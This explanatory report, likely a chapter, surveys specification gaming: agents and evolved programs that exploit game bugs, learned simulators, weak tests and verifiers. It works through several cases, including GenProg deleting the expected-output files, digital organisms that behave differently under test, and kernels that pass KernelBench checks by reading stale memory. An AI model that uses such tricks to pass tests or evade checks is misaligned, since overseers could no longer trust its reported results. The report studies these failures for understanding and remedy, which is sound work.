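A single success shows that a local search can find an undocumented bug using only the screen and the score. But three runs are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens, since one success in three gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the success rate.

The results also don't show that the Freiburg strategy is better at finding bugs than its rival. If the rival had the same one-in-three chance per run, it would miss the bug in all three runs about 30% of the time. Across the eight games, the Freiburg strategy did significantly better in 9 of 24 comparisons and significantly worse in 7.

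Chrabaszcz and colleagues tried keeping the best 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 or 400 variants, with three runs on the game for each number, and chose 50 after seeing the results. They don't say how many of the 15 runs with the other numbers found the bug, so the true success rate could be well above or below one in three.

The researchers didn't compare their method with random search, so it's unclear how much the small steps contributed. Random search might also have found the bug, since they cite work at Uber in which it beat carefully designed algorithms on some Atari games. Judging by the scores, though, the small steps seem to have mattered. Random play earns 189 points on average, the saved networks had already reached several thousand, and the bug appeared only later, in a network that could finish a level.

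The number of games also limits how exact the final part of the exploit could have been. Suppose each game offered one attempt, at the end of the first level. A sequence of eight exact choices that earn nothing on their own comes up by chance about once in 1.7 million attempts, so a run of a few million games could be expected to find a sequence of about that length, but not one of ten. The recipe gsampson35 used on the console, a split-second pause and then a move, is well within that limit.

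## Reinforcement learning agents in a boat race and a hide-and-seek game

The Q*bert search ranked random variants of a network. Many other game-playing agents learn by policy gradients, which make small adjustments and have also led to exploits. A boat-racing agent trained by reinforcement learning circled a lagoon, which earned points from the first lap. In hide-and-seek, agents learned to ride on boxes, but only after about 380 million games.

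### A boat that earned more by not finishing

Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish a boat race ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what happened when researchers at the AI company OpenAI used the score as an agent's reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced.

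The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to return just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more than human players on average. According to OpenAI, it was impossible to score as much by completing the course normally.

The agent scored only modestly higher than human players, unlike in Q*bert, even though its behavior looks extreme. The human players were presumably trying to win the race, and someone who cared only about points could have circled in the lagoon too.

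Some made-up numbers show why circling wins. Suppose the course has 40 targets worth 100 points each, and a good driver hits them all and finishes the race in 100 seconds. That driver earns 4,000 points, or 40 per second. A boat circling the lagoon hits three targets on each 10-second lap, so it earns only 30 points per second. But the driver stops earning points at the finish line, while the circling boat continues and passes 4,000 points on its fourteenth lap. After 160 seconds it has 4,800 points, 20% more than the driver who finished.

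In general, circling beats finishing when

r × T > C + B

where r is the points per second from circling, T is the length of the game, C is the total for the course and B is any bonus for finishing. In the example, B is zero. A bonus of 1,000 points would make finishing the better choice in a game of 160 seconds, by 5,000 points to 4,800. In a game of three minutes, circling would win again with 5,400. A fixed bonus therefore works only if the game is short enough.

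Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is given for steps toward a goal, though in OpenAI's account the points were the game's own score. They note that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. A potential-based scheme gives every situation a number, its potential, and rewards the agent for changes in that number. If the potential is the distance covered along the course, driving 50 meters forward earns 50 points and driving 50 meters back loses 50. A boat that returns to its starting point would earn nothing, however many laps it makes, whereas each lap earned 300 points under the rule in the example.

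The agent could also learn this circling gradually. An agent that still drives badly might hit ten targets and then get stuck, scoring 1,000 points. Each lap in the lagoon would earn it as many as 300 more points. A badly timed lap may still hit one or two targets, so the timing can also improve in small steps. OpenAI's post does not give the algorithm's name or the number of games the agent played, so it is not evidence of how quickly a search finds such a loop.

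Agents found a similar loop in a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, which researchers published in 2019 as a test for teams of agents. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 26 surprising results from machine learning. The designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units or their shields. One faction's shields regenerate, so the agents let them recover and then shot them down again, even when they could have destroyed the units. As in the boat race, the agents earned points from something that renewed itself, and they would have stopped earning them if they had reached the goal.

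### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. The agents could drag boxes, ramps and movable walls around and lock them in place. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 96. At each later step, the hiders received +1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for going too far outside the play area, so agents earned nothing directly for using an object.

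Even small improvements raise this reward. If the seekers can see a hider for 60 of the 144 scored steps, they earn 60 − 84 = −24 points. One more step with a hider in view raises that to −22. Training uses Proximal Policy Optimization, a policy gradient method that discourages large changes to an action's probability in any single update.

The agents developed six strategies in turn. The table shows how many games they had played by the time each one emerged. The figures come from Baker and colleagues, except the last, which comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

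| Team | New strategy | Games so far |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Run away and chase | Early games |
| Hiders | Build shelters from boxes and walls | 25 million |
| Seekers | Push a ramp to the shelter and jump in | 100 million |
| Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers | Ride a box to the shelter | 380 million |
| Hiders | Lock the boxes in advance | 458 million |

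The number of games needed to reach a strategy depends on the run and its settings. Baker and colleagues also report 132.3 million games to reach the fourth strategy, locking the ramps. When OpenAI compared batch sizes (the amount of experience used for each update), agents trained with the two smallest never reached this strategy in the games they were allowed.

### How the other team changes the objective

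The reward rule stayed the same throughout, but a team's reward also depends on what the other team does. Suppose seekers who only chase can see a hider in the open for 100 of the 144 scored steps. They earn 100 − 44 = 56 points. If they fetched a ramp first, they would see a hider for only 80 steps and earn 80 − 64 = 16 points, so training would make fetching ramps less common.

If the hiders learn to shut themselves in, seekers that only chase score −144 because they never see anyone. If a clumsy attempt to use a ramp works one time in ten and then keeps a hider in view for 80 steps, the average score is −128. This is better than chasing, so training makes seekers fetch ramps more often. Simple chasing stopped being a local optimum once the hiders learned to shut themselves in.

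Baker told Quanta Magazine that when one side learns a skill, it is like a beneficial mutation that puts pressure on the others to adapt. The researchers weren't running an evolutionary algorithm, but the comparison fits. Each side only has to improve on what it already does against its current opponent, so neither has to find the sixth strategy from scratch.

OpenAI also trained agents without competition, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely encountered. These agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose, while the competing agents built shelters. This suggests competition, and not just extensive trial and error, led to the useful strategies.

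The opponent makes a new strategy worth having, but it doesn't make the strategy easy to find. After the hiders began locking the ramps, the seekers needed about 270 million more games to find one. By then, according to Quanta Magazine, the researchers suspected that the agents had run out of new strategies.

### How to ride on a box

The hiders had locked the ramps at the edge of the arena, but the seekers could still climb them. The boxes were too high to climb without a ramp, so the seekers learned to drag a box next to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter.

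The seekers could already move objects and climb ramps, so they still had to learn to bring a box to the ramp and move it while standing on top. They may not have needed to complete the whole trip to earn a reward, because a seeker on a box can see over walls, and even a short ride could bring a hider into view for a few time steps.

This would not work with a real crate. A person standing on one can't carry it along by pulling on its handles, because the pull on the crate and the push of the person's feet against it cancel out. In the simulator, an agent moved by applying a force to itself, whether or not it was on the ground. That force acted like a push from outside. When the agent gripped the box beneath it, both moved together. If F is the force, m the agent's mass and M the box's mass, then without friction the pair accelerates at

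F / (m + M)

A real person on a real crate has no such outside push, so F is zero.

### Which behaviors were bugs

OpenAI's post on the experiment has a section on surprising behaviors, in which agents exploited the arena or the physics engine in unintended ways. The technology site Packt Hub lists four of these. One is box surfing, and the others are:

- Hiders ran away with a box and never stopped. In the version that Dharna and colleagues describe, the first arenas had no boundaries, and the hiders held up a wall behind them as they ran, which kept the seekers from seeing them. The researchers added walls around the arena and a penalty for going too far outside.
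- Hiders pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and the seekers could no longer reach it.
- Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves into the air.

Baker and colleagues present shelters, ramps and locked ramps as tool use. They treat box surfing less consistently, listing it as the fifth of their six stages of strategy but also including it among "unwanted behaviors" in their discussion. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team hadn't expected box surfing but found it exciting.

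Dharna and colleagues call box surfing a bug in the physics simulator. That label seems too broad, because the physics engine may have calculated the motion correctly from the force it received. The fault was in how the designers let the agents move. The ramp that passed through a wall is a clearer physics bug, since the engine should have kept the two objects apart. Running away forever needed no error in the physics, because the arena gave the agents unlimited room and running away satisfied the scoring rule.

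Box surfing was probably also a new exploit. OpenAI reports that it didn't know its environment supported some of the strategies, and Baker's surprise suggests that this was one of them. However, OpenAI built the arena for the experiment, so few people had had a chance to find its flaws. A bug that went unfound during years of public play, like the one in Q*bert, is stronger evidence that a search can find what people miss.

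The StarCraft agents also earned rewards by leaving the area where they were supposed to play. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents had learned to run out of the simulator's "field of control," after which the game's built-in computer player took over their units and fought competently. The team saw the rewards rising and thought the agents were learning to fight, until the researchers watched the battles. They then changed the boundary so that the built-in player no longer took over.

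### How much search, and whether the agents planned

By the time box surfing appeared, the agents had played about 380 million games, or 91 billion steps. The Q*bert runs took roughly one million to several million games, though the games are too different for the ratio to mean much. No such count exists for CoastRunners. The games can still be compared by how their rewards arrive. The boat gains points from each lap, while a surfing seeker must perform several actions in the right order before it sees a hider.

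Box surfing may have taken so long to emerge because the seekers didn't try it at all for most of those games. They may also have done it now and then, but too rarely or too clumsily for training to reinforce it. Someone would have to count the early attempts in recordings of the games to find out how often it happened by chance.

Policy gradients can produce behavior that looks like planning, such as a seeker dragging a box to a ramp long before it needs the box, without the agent forecasting anything. Baker and colleagues multiplied the weight of a reward by 0.998 for each step of delay, so a reward that came 100 steps after an action still counted for 0.998^100, or 82%, of its full value when training adjusted the probability of that action. The method also credits useless actions that happened to precede the reward. Over many games, the effects of this credit tend to average out, while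 useful actions keep appearing before success.

Each hide-and-seek agent's policy chose actions directly from what the agent observed and remembered. Unlike some chess programs, it had no procedure that listed possible plans and tested them, so nothing in its design makes it an optimizer by Hubinger's definition. A large network could still learn to do something like planning internally, and good play alone can't rule that out. The boat agent's algorithm is unnamed, so the same doubt applies, but the agent could circle without planning, just by reacting to the positions of its boat and the targets.

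OpenAI generated the rooms and walls at random, so the hide-and-seek policies also had to work in more than one arena and could not succeed just by memorizing a fixed series of moves. By contrast, the Q*bert policy that triggered the blinking platforms usually failed to do so when the starting delay changed.

### More recent agents

In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle in NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. The Oracle lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels, and earlier methods often failed to reach it. The new agent succeeded in 40% of games, but the researchers found that it spent its time on the first level. As Dharna and colleagues recount, it killed and ate a yellow mold, a monster that makes the player hallucinate. Other monsters then appeared to change shape at every step. Eventually one next to the agent looked like the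 Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as finding the Oracle.

The agent had to take several actions to carry out this exploit before the task gave any reward. But it also received reward from a model trained on a language model's judgments of what looked like progress in NetHack. The researchers suspected that this extra reward led the agent to rarer parts of the game, which would explain why earlier algorithms hadn't found the exploit.

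Researchers at the game company Electronic Arts have since trained agents to look for exploits on purpose. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) tested the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on a single solution, so the researchers extended it to train a population of agents that scored in different ways. One experiment found six exploits, similar to those human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. This is good evidence that such agents can match human testers, but not that they find exploits people overlook.

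*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) describes a case closer to Q*bert. The researchers' program found a previously undocumented bug in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a key keeps reappearing and allows an endless loop of rewards. They were studying exploration, not looking for bugs. Montezuma's Revenge is a standard test of exploration because its rewards are far apart.

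The program runs multiple copies of the game, 32 in some experiments, and plays each at random for between 3 and 20 steps. It then picks the surviving copy with the most points as the winner, breaking ties by choosing the one in the least familiar situation. Copies that have died restart from the winner's position, and occasionally all the others do too. This is local search because each attempt adds a few random moves to a saved game and the program favors the highest-scoring attempts. Once one copy collects the key a second time, the rest can restart from there.

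The saved games give this search an advantage that the Q*bert program lacked. A player that always starts from the beginning has to repeat hundreds of moves before each new chance at the key, while a program that restores the game just before that point has to find only the last few moves. Mhammedi and Cohan train a policy only afterward, from the games the search recorded, so no trained player was involved in finding the bug.

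## A small controller that exploited a learned simulator

The boat-racing and hide-and-seek agents trained in simulators that people had written. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) instead trained a neural network to imitate a game, then trained a small controller inside the imitation. The controller learned to stop the imitated monsters from firing, which doesn't work in the actual game.

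The game was Take Cover, a scenario based on the shooter Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player can only move left, move right or stay still. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

### Three networks

Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. They used the recordings to train the first two of these networks:

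- An image compressor with 4.4 million weights reduces each frame to 64 numbers, from which it can redraw the frame approximately.
- A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next, predicts what comes next. It takes the current 64 numbers and the player's move, and predicts the next 64 numbers and the probability that the player dies. It has 1.7 million weights.
- A controller chooses the move. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. A low total means left, a middling one means stay, and a high one means right. The inputs are the 64 numbers for the current frame and 1,024 numbers from the predictor's memory, so the controller has 1,088 weights.

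The trained predictor can replace the game. The program feeds each prediction back in as the next input, and ends the game when the predicted probability of death passes 50%. The predictor gives a range of possible next values for each number, as a mixture of five bell curves. The program draws from these at random, which allows for sudden events such as a monster firing.

### How CMA-ES trained the controller

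Only the controller learned inside the imitated game. Ha and Schmidhuber trained it with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). Like the Q*bert program, CMA-ES makes random variants of the current weights and moves toward a weighted average of the best ones. The Q*bert program varied every weight independently and by the same typical amount, but CMA-ES adjusts how much it varies each weight and which weights it varies together, based on what has worked.

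Each variant is m + σy, where m is the list of current weights, σ is the step size, and y is random noise with covariance matrix C. This matrix records how much each weight varies and how strongly each pair of weights varies together. In simplified form, the update after each generation is:

new C = (1 − c) × C + c × (w₁y₁y₁ᵀ + w₂y₂y₂ᵀ + …)

Here c is a small learning rate, y₁ is the noise that produced the best variant, w₁ is that variant's share, and y₁y₁ᵀ is the table of products of every pair of entries in y₁. If the best variants tend to raise one weight and lower another, the product of those two changes is negative, so later noise more often moves the two weights in opposite directions. The cloud of variants starts out round and stretches along the directions that produced the best variants.

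C has 592,416 distinct entries for 1,088 weights. It would have more than a trillion for the Q*bert network, so the method suits only small networks. Even with 1,088 weights, C changes slowly at the usual settings, so the cloud probably stayed nearly round in most directions.

Each generation had 64 controllers, each of which played 16 games with different random seeds. A controller's fitness was its average survival time. The paper's figure of 1,800 generations is for a separate car-racing task, where the controller trained in the real game. In *world models experiments* (2018), a guide to reproducing the work, Ha writes that 200 generations were enough for decent results in Doom and that continuing to nearly 1,800 added little. A run of 200 generations tests 12,800 controllers in about 205,000 imagined games, fewer than the million or more in a Q*bert run.

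### Monsters that never fired

In some games during early experiments, the controller moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing any fireballs. In other games, its movements made fireballs vanish as they began to form.

An imagined fireball exists only as numbers in the predictor's output and memory. The player's moves are inputs to the predictor, so they also change what it predicts next. The recordings contained only random moves, so they had few examples of a player that kept moving in one particular way whenever a fireball was forming. They therefore did little to correct a false prediction that such movements would put the fireball out. A controller that prevented even a few fireballs would survive slightly longer, and selection could build on that small advantage.

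The controller could also read the predictor's memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing the internal state of a game engine, while a normal player sees only the screen. CMA-ES used only the scores, but the controllers it tested could react to the hidden numbers that determined whether a monster would fire. Ha and Schmidhuber removed this access only in the car-racing task, so it's unclear how much the exploit depended on it.

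Like the Q*bert player, the controller had no means of planning, so the search that found the exploit took place in training.

### Scores at five temperatures

Ha and Schmidhuber made the flaw harder to exploit by adding randomness to the predictor, with the amount controlled by a setting called the temperature, τ. The program raises the probability of each bell curve in the mixture to the power 1/τ, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and widens the curves as τ rises. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the predictor gives a monster a 10% chance of firing. That chance rises to 13% at 1.15 and 16% at 1.30, but falls to 1.2% at 0.5 and to about one in 3.5 billion at 0.1.

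The table shows the average survival time, with the standard deviation between games, for controllers trained at five temperatures. Each score in the real game is an average over 100 games.

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
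| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | – | 210 ± 108 |

Anyone who chose a controller by its score in the model would have picked the one that did worst in the real game. Controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures scored almost perfectly in the model but did no better than random moves in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber describe the controller from the lowest temperature as worse than random, but the 17-step gap could easily be due to chance.

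However, the result at the lowest temperature, 0.1, is weak evidence about search. At that setting the imagined monsters fail to fire whatever the player does, so almost any controller would score about 2,100, and selection would have no meaningful differences in score to act on. Testing random controllers in the model at each temperature would show how much of the false score came from the search, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

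At higher temperatures, the simulator more often draws an unlikely continuation, so a movement that usually stops a fireball sometimes fails. A controller that relies on this trick then dies in some of its 16 games. Dodging is affected less because it works however a fireball arises. The randomness therefore makes dodging score better than the trick, and the same local search that found the exploit can now find good play.

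Too much randomness makes the game hard to learn. Imagined fireballs move erratically, and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. Raising the temperature from 1.15 to 1.30 reduced the score in the real game from 1,092 to 753, though the results became much more consistent. Ha's released code uses 1.25, and he reports that its controller averages over 900 in the real game.

Only scores from the real game show which temperature is best, so this remedy still needs some access to that game. The table also seems to be based on only one trained controller per temperature. Repeating the training might change the order of 1.00, 1.15 and 1.30, but it would probably not close the gap between them and the two lowest temperatures.

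### Why a small search was enough

A hand-written physics engine applies the same rules everywhere, so its errors tend to appear only under particular conditions, such as very fast twitching. A learned predictor only approximates the rules, and it can be wrong wherever the recordings contained few examples. This one didn't track the number of monsters correctly. The search also tends to move toward the errors, because any controller that plays differently from the random player in the recordings reaches situations that are rare in them.

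A hypothetical example shows how much the number of flaws matters. Suppose 1% of all possible controllers score well because of an error in the predictor. A generation of 64 random controllers then has a 47% chance of including at least one of them, and five such generations have a 96% chance. If only one controller in a million benefits from an error, 12,800 random controllers have a 1.3% chance of including one. Small steps and partial payoffs can improve these odds, but they are hardly necessary in the first case.

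*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal version of the claim that such flaws are common. It calls a learned model exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

score of A in the model > score of B in the model

while

score of A in reality < score of B in reality.

In Doom, A could be a controller that suppresses imagined fireballs and B one that dodges them. The paper proves that if the set of policies is large enough, such a pair exists for essentially every imperfect model, except those that rank all policies correctly or give them all the same score. But the proof doesn't show that a search will end up with A, or that the difference in scores will be large enough to matter.

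### Exploitation in newer learned simulators

Researchers now train robots in learned models, where the same problem is common. *RENEW* (2026) calls it the central vulnerability of reinforcement learning with a learned model. One remedy is to penalize the policy for entering situations in which the model is unreliable. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained a model with five separate prediction heads for a four-legged robot. The heads tend to agree where data is plentiful and disagree where it is scarce, so the researchers used

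r − λu

as the reward, where r is the ordinary reward, u is the disagreement between the heads, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model but failed outside it, where the robot often collided with things or couldn't walk. At 2.0 or above, the robot often just stood still. At 1.0, it walked well both in the model and outside it. As with temperature in the Doom experiment, setting λ too low left the exploit in place and setting it too high prevented learning.

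Dai, Yang and colleagues measured this trade-off on a two-legged robot in *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026). They adapted a learned model to a heavy load or a slippery floor, then continued training the robot's policy inside that model. The table gives the robot's success rate over 500 test runs in a conventional simulator, which stood in for reality.

| Training in the learned model | Heavy load | Slippery floor |
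|---|---|---|
| Moderate penalty, 100 imagined steps | 97.0% | 93.6% |
| No penalty | 94.4% | 77.6% |
| Penalty ten times as large | 83.4% | 60.4% |
| 10 imagined steps | 91.2% | 86.6% |
| 1,000 imagined steps | 71.4% | 12.6% |

The length of the imagined runs mattered most. Prediction errors can compound from step to step, as the energy error did in the example of the block on a spring. The collapse to 12.6% could have happened without the policy exploiting the model, since practicing in a badly wrong simulation could ruin a policy even if it never found a trick. The improvement from a moderate penalty is better evidence of exploitation, because the penalty specifically discourages visits to doubtful situations.

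Another remedy is to train the model on more varied behavior. Dai and colleagues kept the amount of data at 40,000 time steps and changed only the number of policies that produced it. The final robot controller earned a normalized score of 0.15 with data from one policy, 0.42 with 50 policies, and 0.90 with 320. They also tested the full method on a physical robot, with data from 20 policies. They ran five trials with a load and five on an oily surface. The original controller failed all of them, while the adapted one succeeded in four with the load and all five on the oily surface.

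In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a model that predicts video of a robot arm. Models trained on human demonstrations, which mostly show successes, often predicted a successful grasp when the real one would miss. Policies trained in such a model learned to exploit these errors, and their real success rate fell. Training the model on 30 hours of the robot's own unsupervised play, including its failures, produced policies that did up to 65% better in real trials.

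Some of the policies that exploited the weaker models still worked well on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that these policies also learned something useful in training, and that their tricks did little harm because the situations that triggered them never arose in reality. Longer training could reduce performance on the real robot as the policies adapted more closely to the model's mistakes. The researchers also found that random variation in the predicted video made policies more robust, much as a higher temperature did in Doom.

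A better-informed search doesn't necessarily exploit a learned model more. The method in *Dream-MPC* (2026) uses the model's equations to find which changes to the next few actions would most improve the predicted result, whereas CMA-ES used only final scores. On a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, the predicted and actual rewards differed little over ten test runs for each of three trained versions. *Dream-MPC* attributes this to looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, which gives errors little time to build up before a real observation corrects them.

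## Evolved programs that passed tests without doing the task

The controller in the learned version of Doom exploited errors in a simulated world. Programmers usually score software by counting the tests it passes, and evolutionary algorithms have exploited gaps in those tests too. A well-known example is GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs automatically.

A programmer gives GenProg a program with a bug and a set of tests. GenProg makes many copies with small random edits, such as deleting a statement or inserting one from elsewhere in the same program. It runs the tests on each copy and makes more new variants from the copies that pass more tests. The tests are GenProg's only information about what the program should do. Lehman and colleagues point out that people write such tests with human programmers in mind, so the tests may not rule out repairs that no human would submit.

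### Three gaps in GenProg's tests

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, and it passed.

A typical test of this kind compares each number with the next:

a₁ ≤ a₂, a₂ ≤ a₃, and so on.

The tests checked that the numbers in the output were in order, but not that they were the same numbers the program received. An empty list passes because it has no pairs to compare. GenProg may have needed only one edit to produce one, since deleting the statement that fills the list might be enough.

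In other experiments, programs scored higher the closer their output came to the ideal output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the text files when it ran. With no file to compare against, the test function gave full marks to that program and all the others.

An exploit usually spreads because the programs that carry it leave more offspring. Here, deleting the files raised every program's score to the same level, so the program that deleted them gained no advantage, and selection no longer favored good repairs over bad ones. Giving each program its own copy of the files would have limited the damage to the program that deleted them, and failing any program whose target file was missing would have removed the reward for deletion.

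Another project limited how much processor time a program could use, to stop programs that ran indefinitely. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which never reached the limit because a sleeping program does no computing. A limit on elapsed time would have caught them. Lehman and colleagues don't say how the sleeping programs did on the other tests, so it's unclear how much they gained. In all three cases, the researchers changed the fitness function or banned the behavior, and GenProg eventually produced working repairs.

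A program can also win by crashing its opponents. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved network, opened with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. The network set the coordinates of its move with an exponential function, so a small change in the input could shift the move enormously. For example, raising x from 5 to 15 raises eˣ from 148 to about 3.3 million, and a square board that wide has over ten trillion squares.

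### Food, poison, food, poison

Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues evolved networks to study how a network can learn something new without forgetting what it knows. They showed each network a series of objects several times and rewarded or punished it for eating them. They changed which objects were poisonous in every generation, so each network had to learn the answers during its lifetime rather than inherit them.

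Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they were shown. The objects always alternated between food and poison, so a network could alternate between eating and refusing by reversing its most recent reward.

Alternating between eating and not eating can produce fewer mistakes than learning which objects are food. Suppose a network sees three foods and three poisons four times each, with food and poison alternating. A network that learns by tasting has to eat each poison once, so it makes at least three mistakes. A network that alternates makes at most one, on the first object, and can be much simpler. When the researchers shuffled the objects, alternating was right only about half the time, and the problem disappeared.

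### Organisms that stopped copying themselves under test

Charles Ofria's digital organisms were small programs that copied themselves, with no fitness function to grade them. The ones that copied faster became more common. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran their code faster, so they copied faster.

Ofria wanted to study how organisms withstand frequent mutations without the advantage of faster copying interfering. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied faster than its parent, the system eliminated it. Otherwise, it stayed in the population.

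Ofria tested mutant digital organisms and removed any that copied themselves faster than their parents. Copying speeds stayed constant at first but later began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and that they had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. A mutant that made no copies during the test was not faster than its parent, so it passed.

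Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs, like those in the normal environment. This helped, but speeds still rose because the organisms used the randomness to perform the tasks only some of the time. A fast organism could pass the test if it happened not to perform them there.

A simplified calculation shows why this could pay. Suppose a task doubles copying speed, and an organism performs it with probability p. The test eliminates a mutant if it performs the task while under test. A new mutant therefore survives its first test with probability 1 − p. After that, it makes 1 + p copies on average for every copy an ordinary organism makes. If a fraction u of these copies carry a new mutation and have to take the test, its line grows in each generation by a factor of

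(1 + p) × (1 − up)

relative to ordinary organisms. The table uses u = 0.2.

| Performs the task | Survives the first test | Relative growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 time in 10 | 90% | 1.08 |
| Half the time | 50% | 1.35 |
| Always | 0% | – |

A mutant that performs the task half the time has a 50% chance of being eliminated immediately. Allowing for that risk, its expected number of descendants is 1.2 times that of an ordinary organism after three generations (0.5 × 1.35³) and about ten times after ten. Even performing the task one time in ten helps, so selection could build on a slight tendency to perform it.

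The outcome depends heavily on how often the system tests. If every copy carried a mutation and took the test, a line that performed the task half the time would have a growth factor of 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and would die out. It would grow only if the task more than tripled copying speed.

Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and eliminating any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. The exploits had worked because he judged an organism's whole life by a brief test, which the new check replaced with measurements from the actual population.

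### When a language model writes the mutations

GenProg edits programs at random, but newer systems use a language model to make the edits. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and gives some of the better ones to a language model to improve. An ordinary program, the verifier, then scores each new version. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tests AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and describes it as local search among programs, although one rewrite by a language model can change far more than one of GenProg's edits.

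Most of the programs searched for a mathematical object within a fixed time limit instead of constructing one directly, and each program's score was that of the best object it found. One slow call to the language model could therefore produce a program that quickly searched millions of candidates, any of which might expose a flaw in the verifier.

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon," in which the system exploited loopholes in the setup instead of finding genuine solutions. One cause was a verifier that checked only selected points when a condition had to hold at every point. For example, a problem might require a function to be positive or nonnegative everywhere, while the verifier tests it only on a grid.

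A made-up problem shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose the task is to make the area under a curve between 0 and 1 as small as possible without letting the curve go below zero. The best possible area is 0. The verifier checks the curve at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Now consider

f(x) = −c × sin²(10πx)

This function is zero at every point the verifier checks and negative everywhere in between. Its area is −c/2, so c = 1,000 gives an impossible area of −500. The search can reach this gradually, because c = 0.01 already beats every honest answer and each increase in c improves the score. A finer grid doesn't prevent this, since a higher-frequency wave can be zero at all of its points.

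A verifier can close the gap by limiting how steeply the function may change. If the slope never exceeds L in either direction and the grid points are a distance h apart, the function can fall by at most Lh/2 between a grid point and the midpoint to the next, so the verifier can require a value of at least Lh/2 at every grid point. The function above has slopes of up to 10πc, so it would need a value of about 1.57c at each grid point, but its value at those points is zero.

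Despite the loopholes, AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of the 67 problems and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). People can also check a mathematical construction afterward more easily than most software, because they can examine the object itself.

### False speed-ups on graphics chips

Researchers also use language models to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that do calculations on graphics chips. A new kernel's score is usually how many times faster it runs than a standard one, so an error in timing it or checking its output can produce an enormous score.

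In February 2025, Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that an outside user had examined some of the kernels and found that they cheated. Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

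KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 such tasks, had a weakness that made this kind of exploit possible. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) explains that KernelBench ran the standard kernel before the new one, so the correct answer could still be in the chip's memory when the new kernel started. If a kernel that does nothing receives the same block of memory for its output, the test finds the old answer there and marks the kernel correct. Such a kernel also runs very fast. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that do nothing among the common exploits.

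In a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Sakana AI's Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a revised system on 200 KernelBench tasks and found false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The average speed-up was 3.13 times across all the tasks and 1.49 times after they excluded the flawed ones. The second average covers fewer tasks, so the difference isn't an exact measure of the cheating, but a single false speed-up of 120 times would add about 0.6 to the average of 200 tasks.

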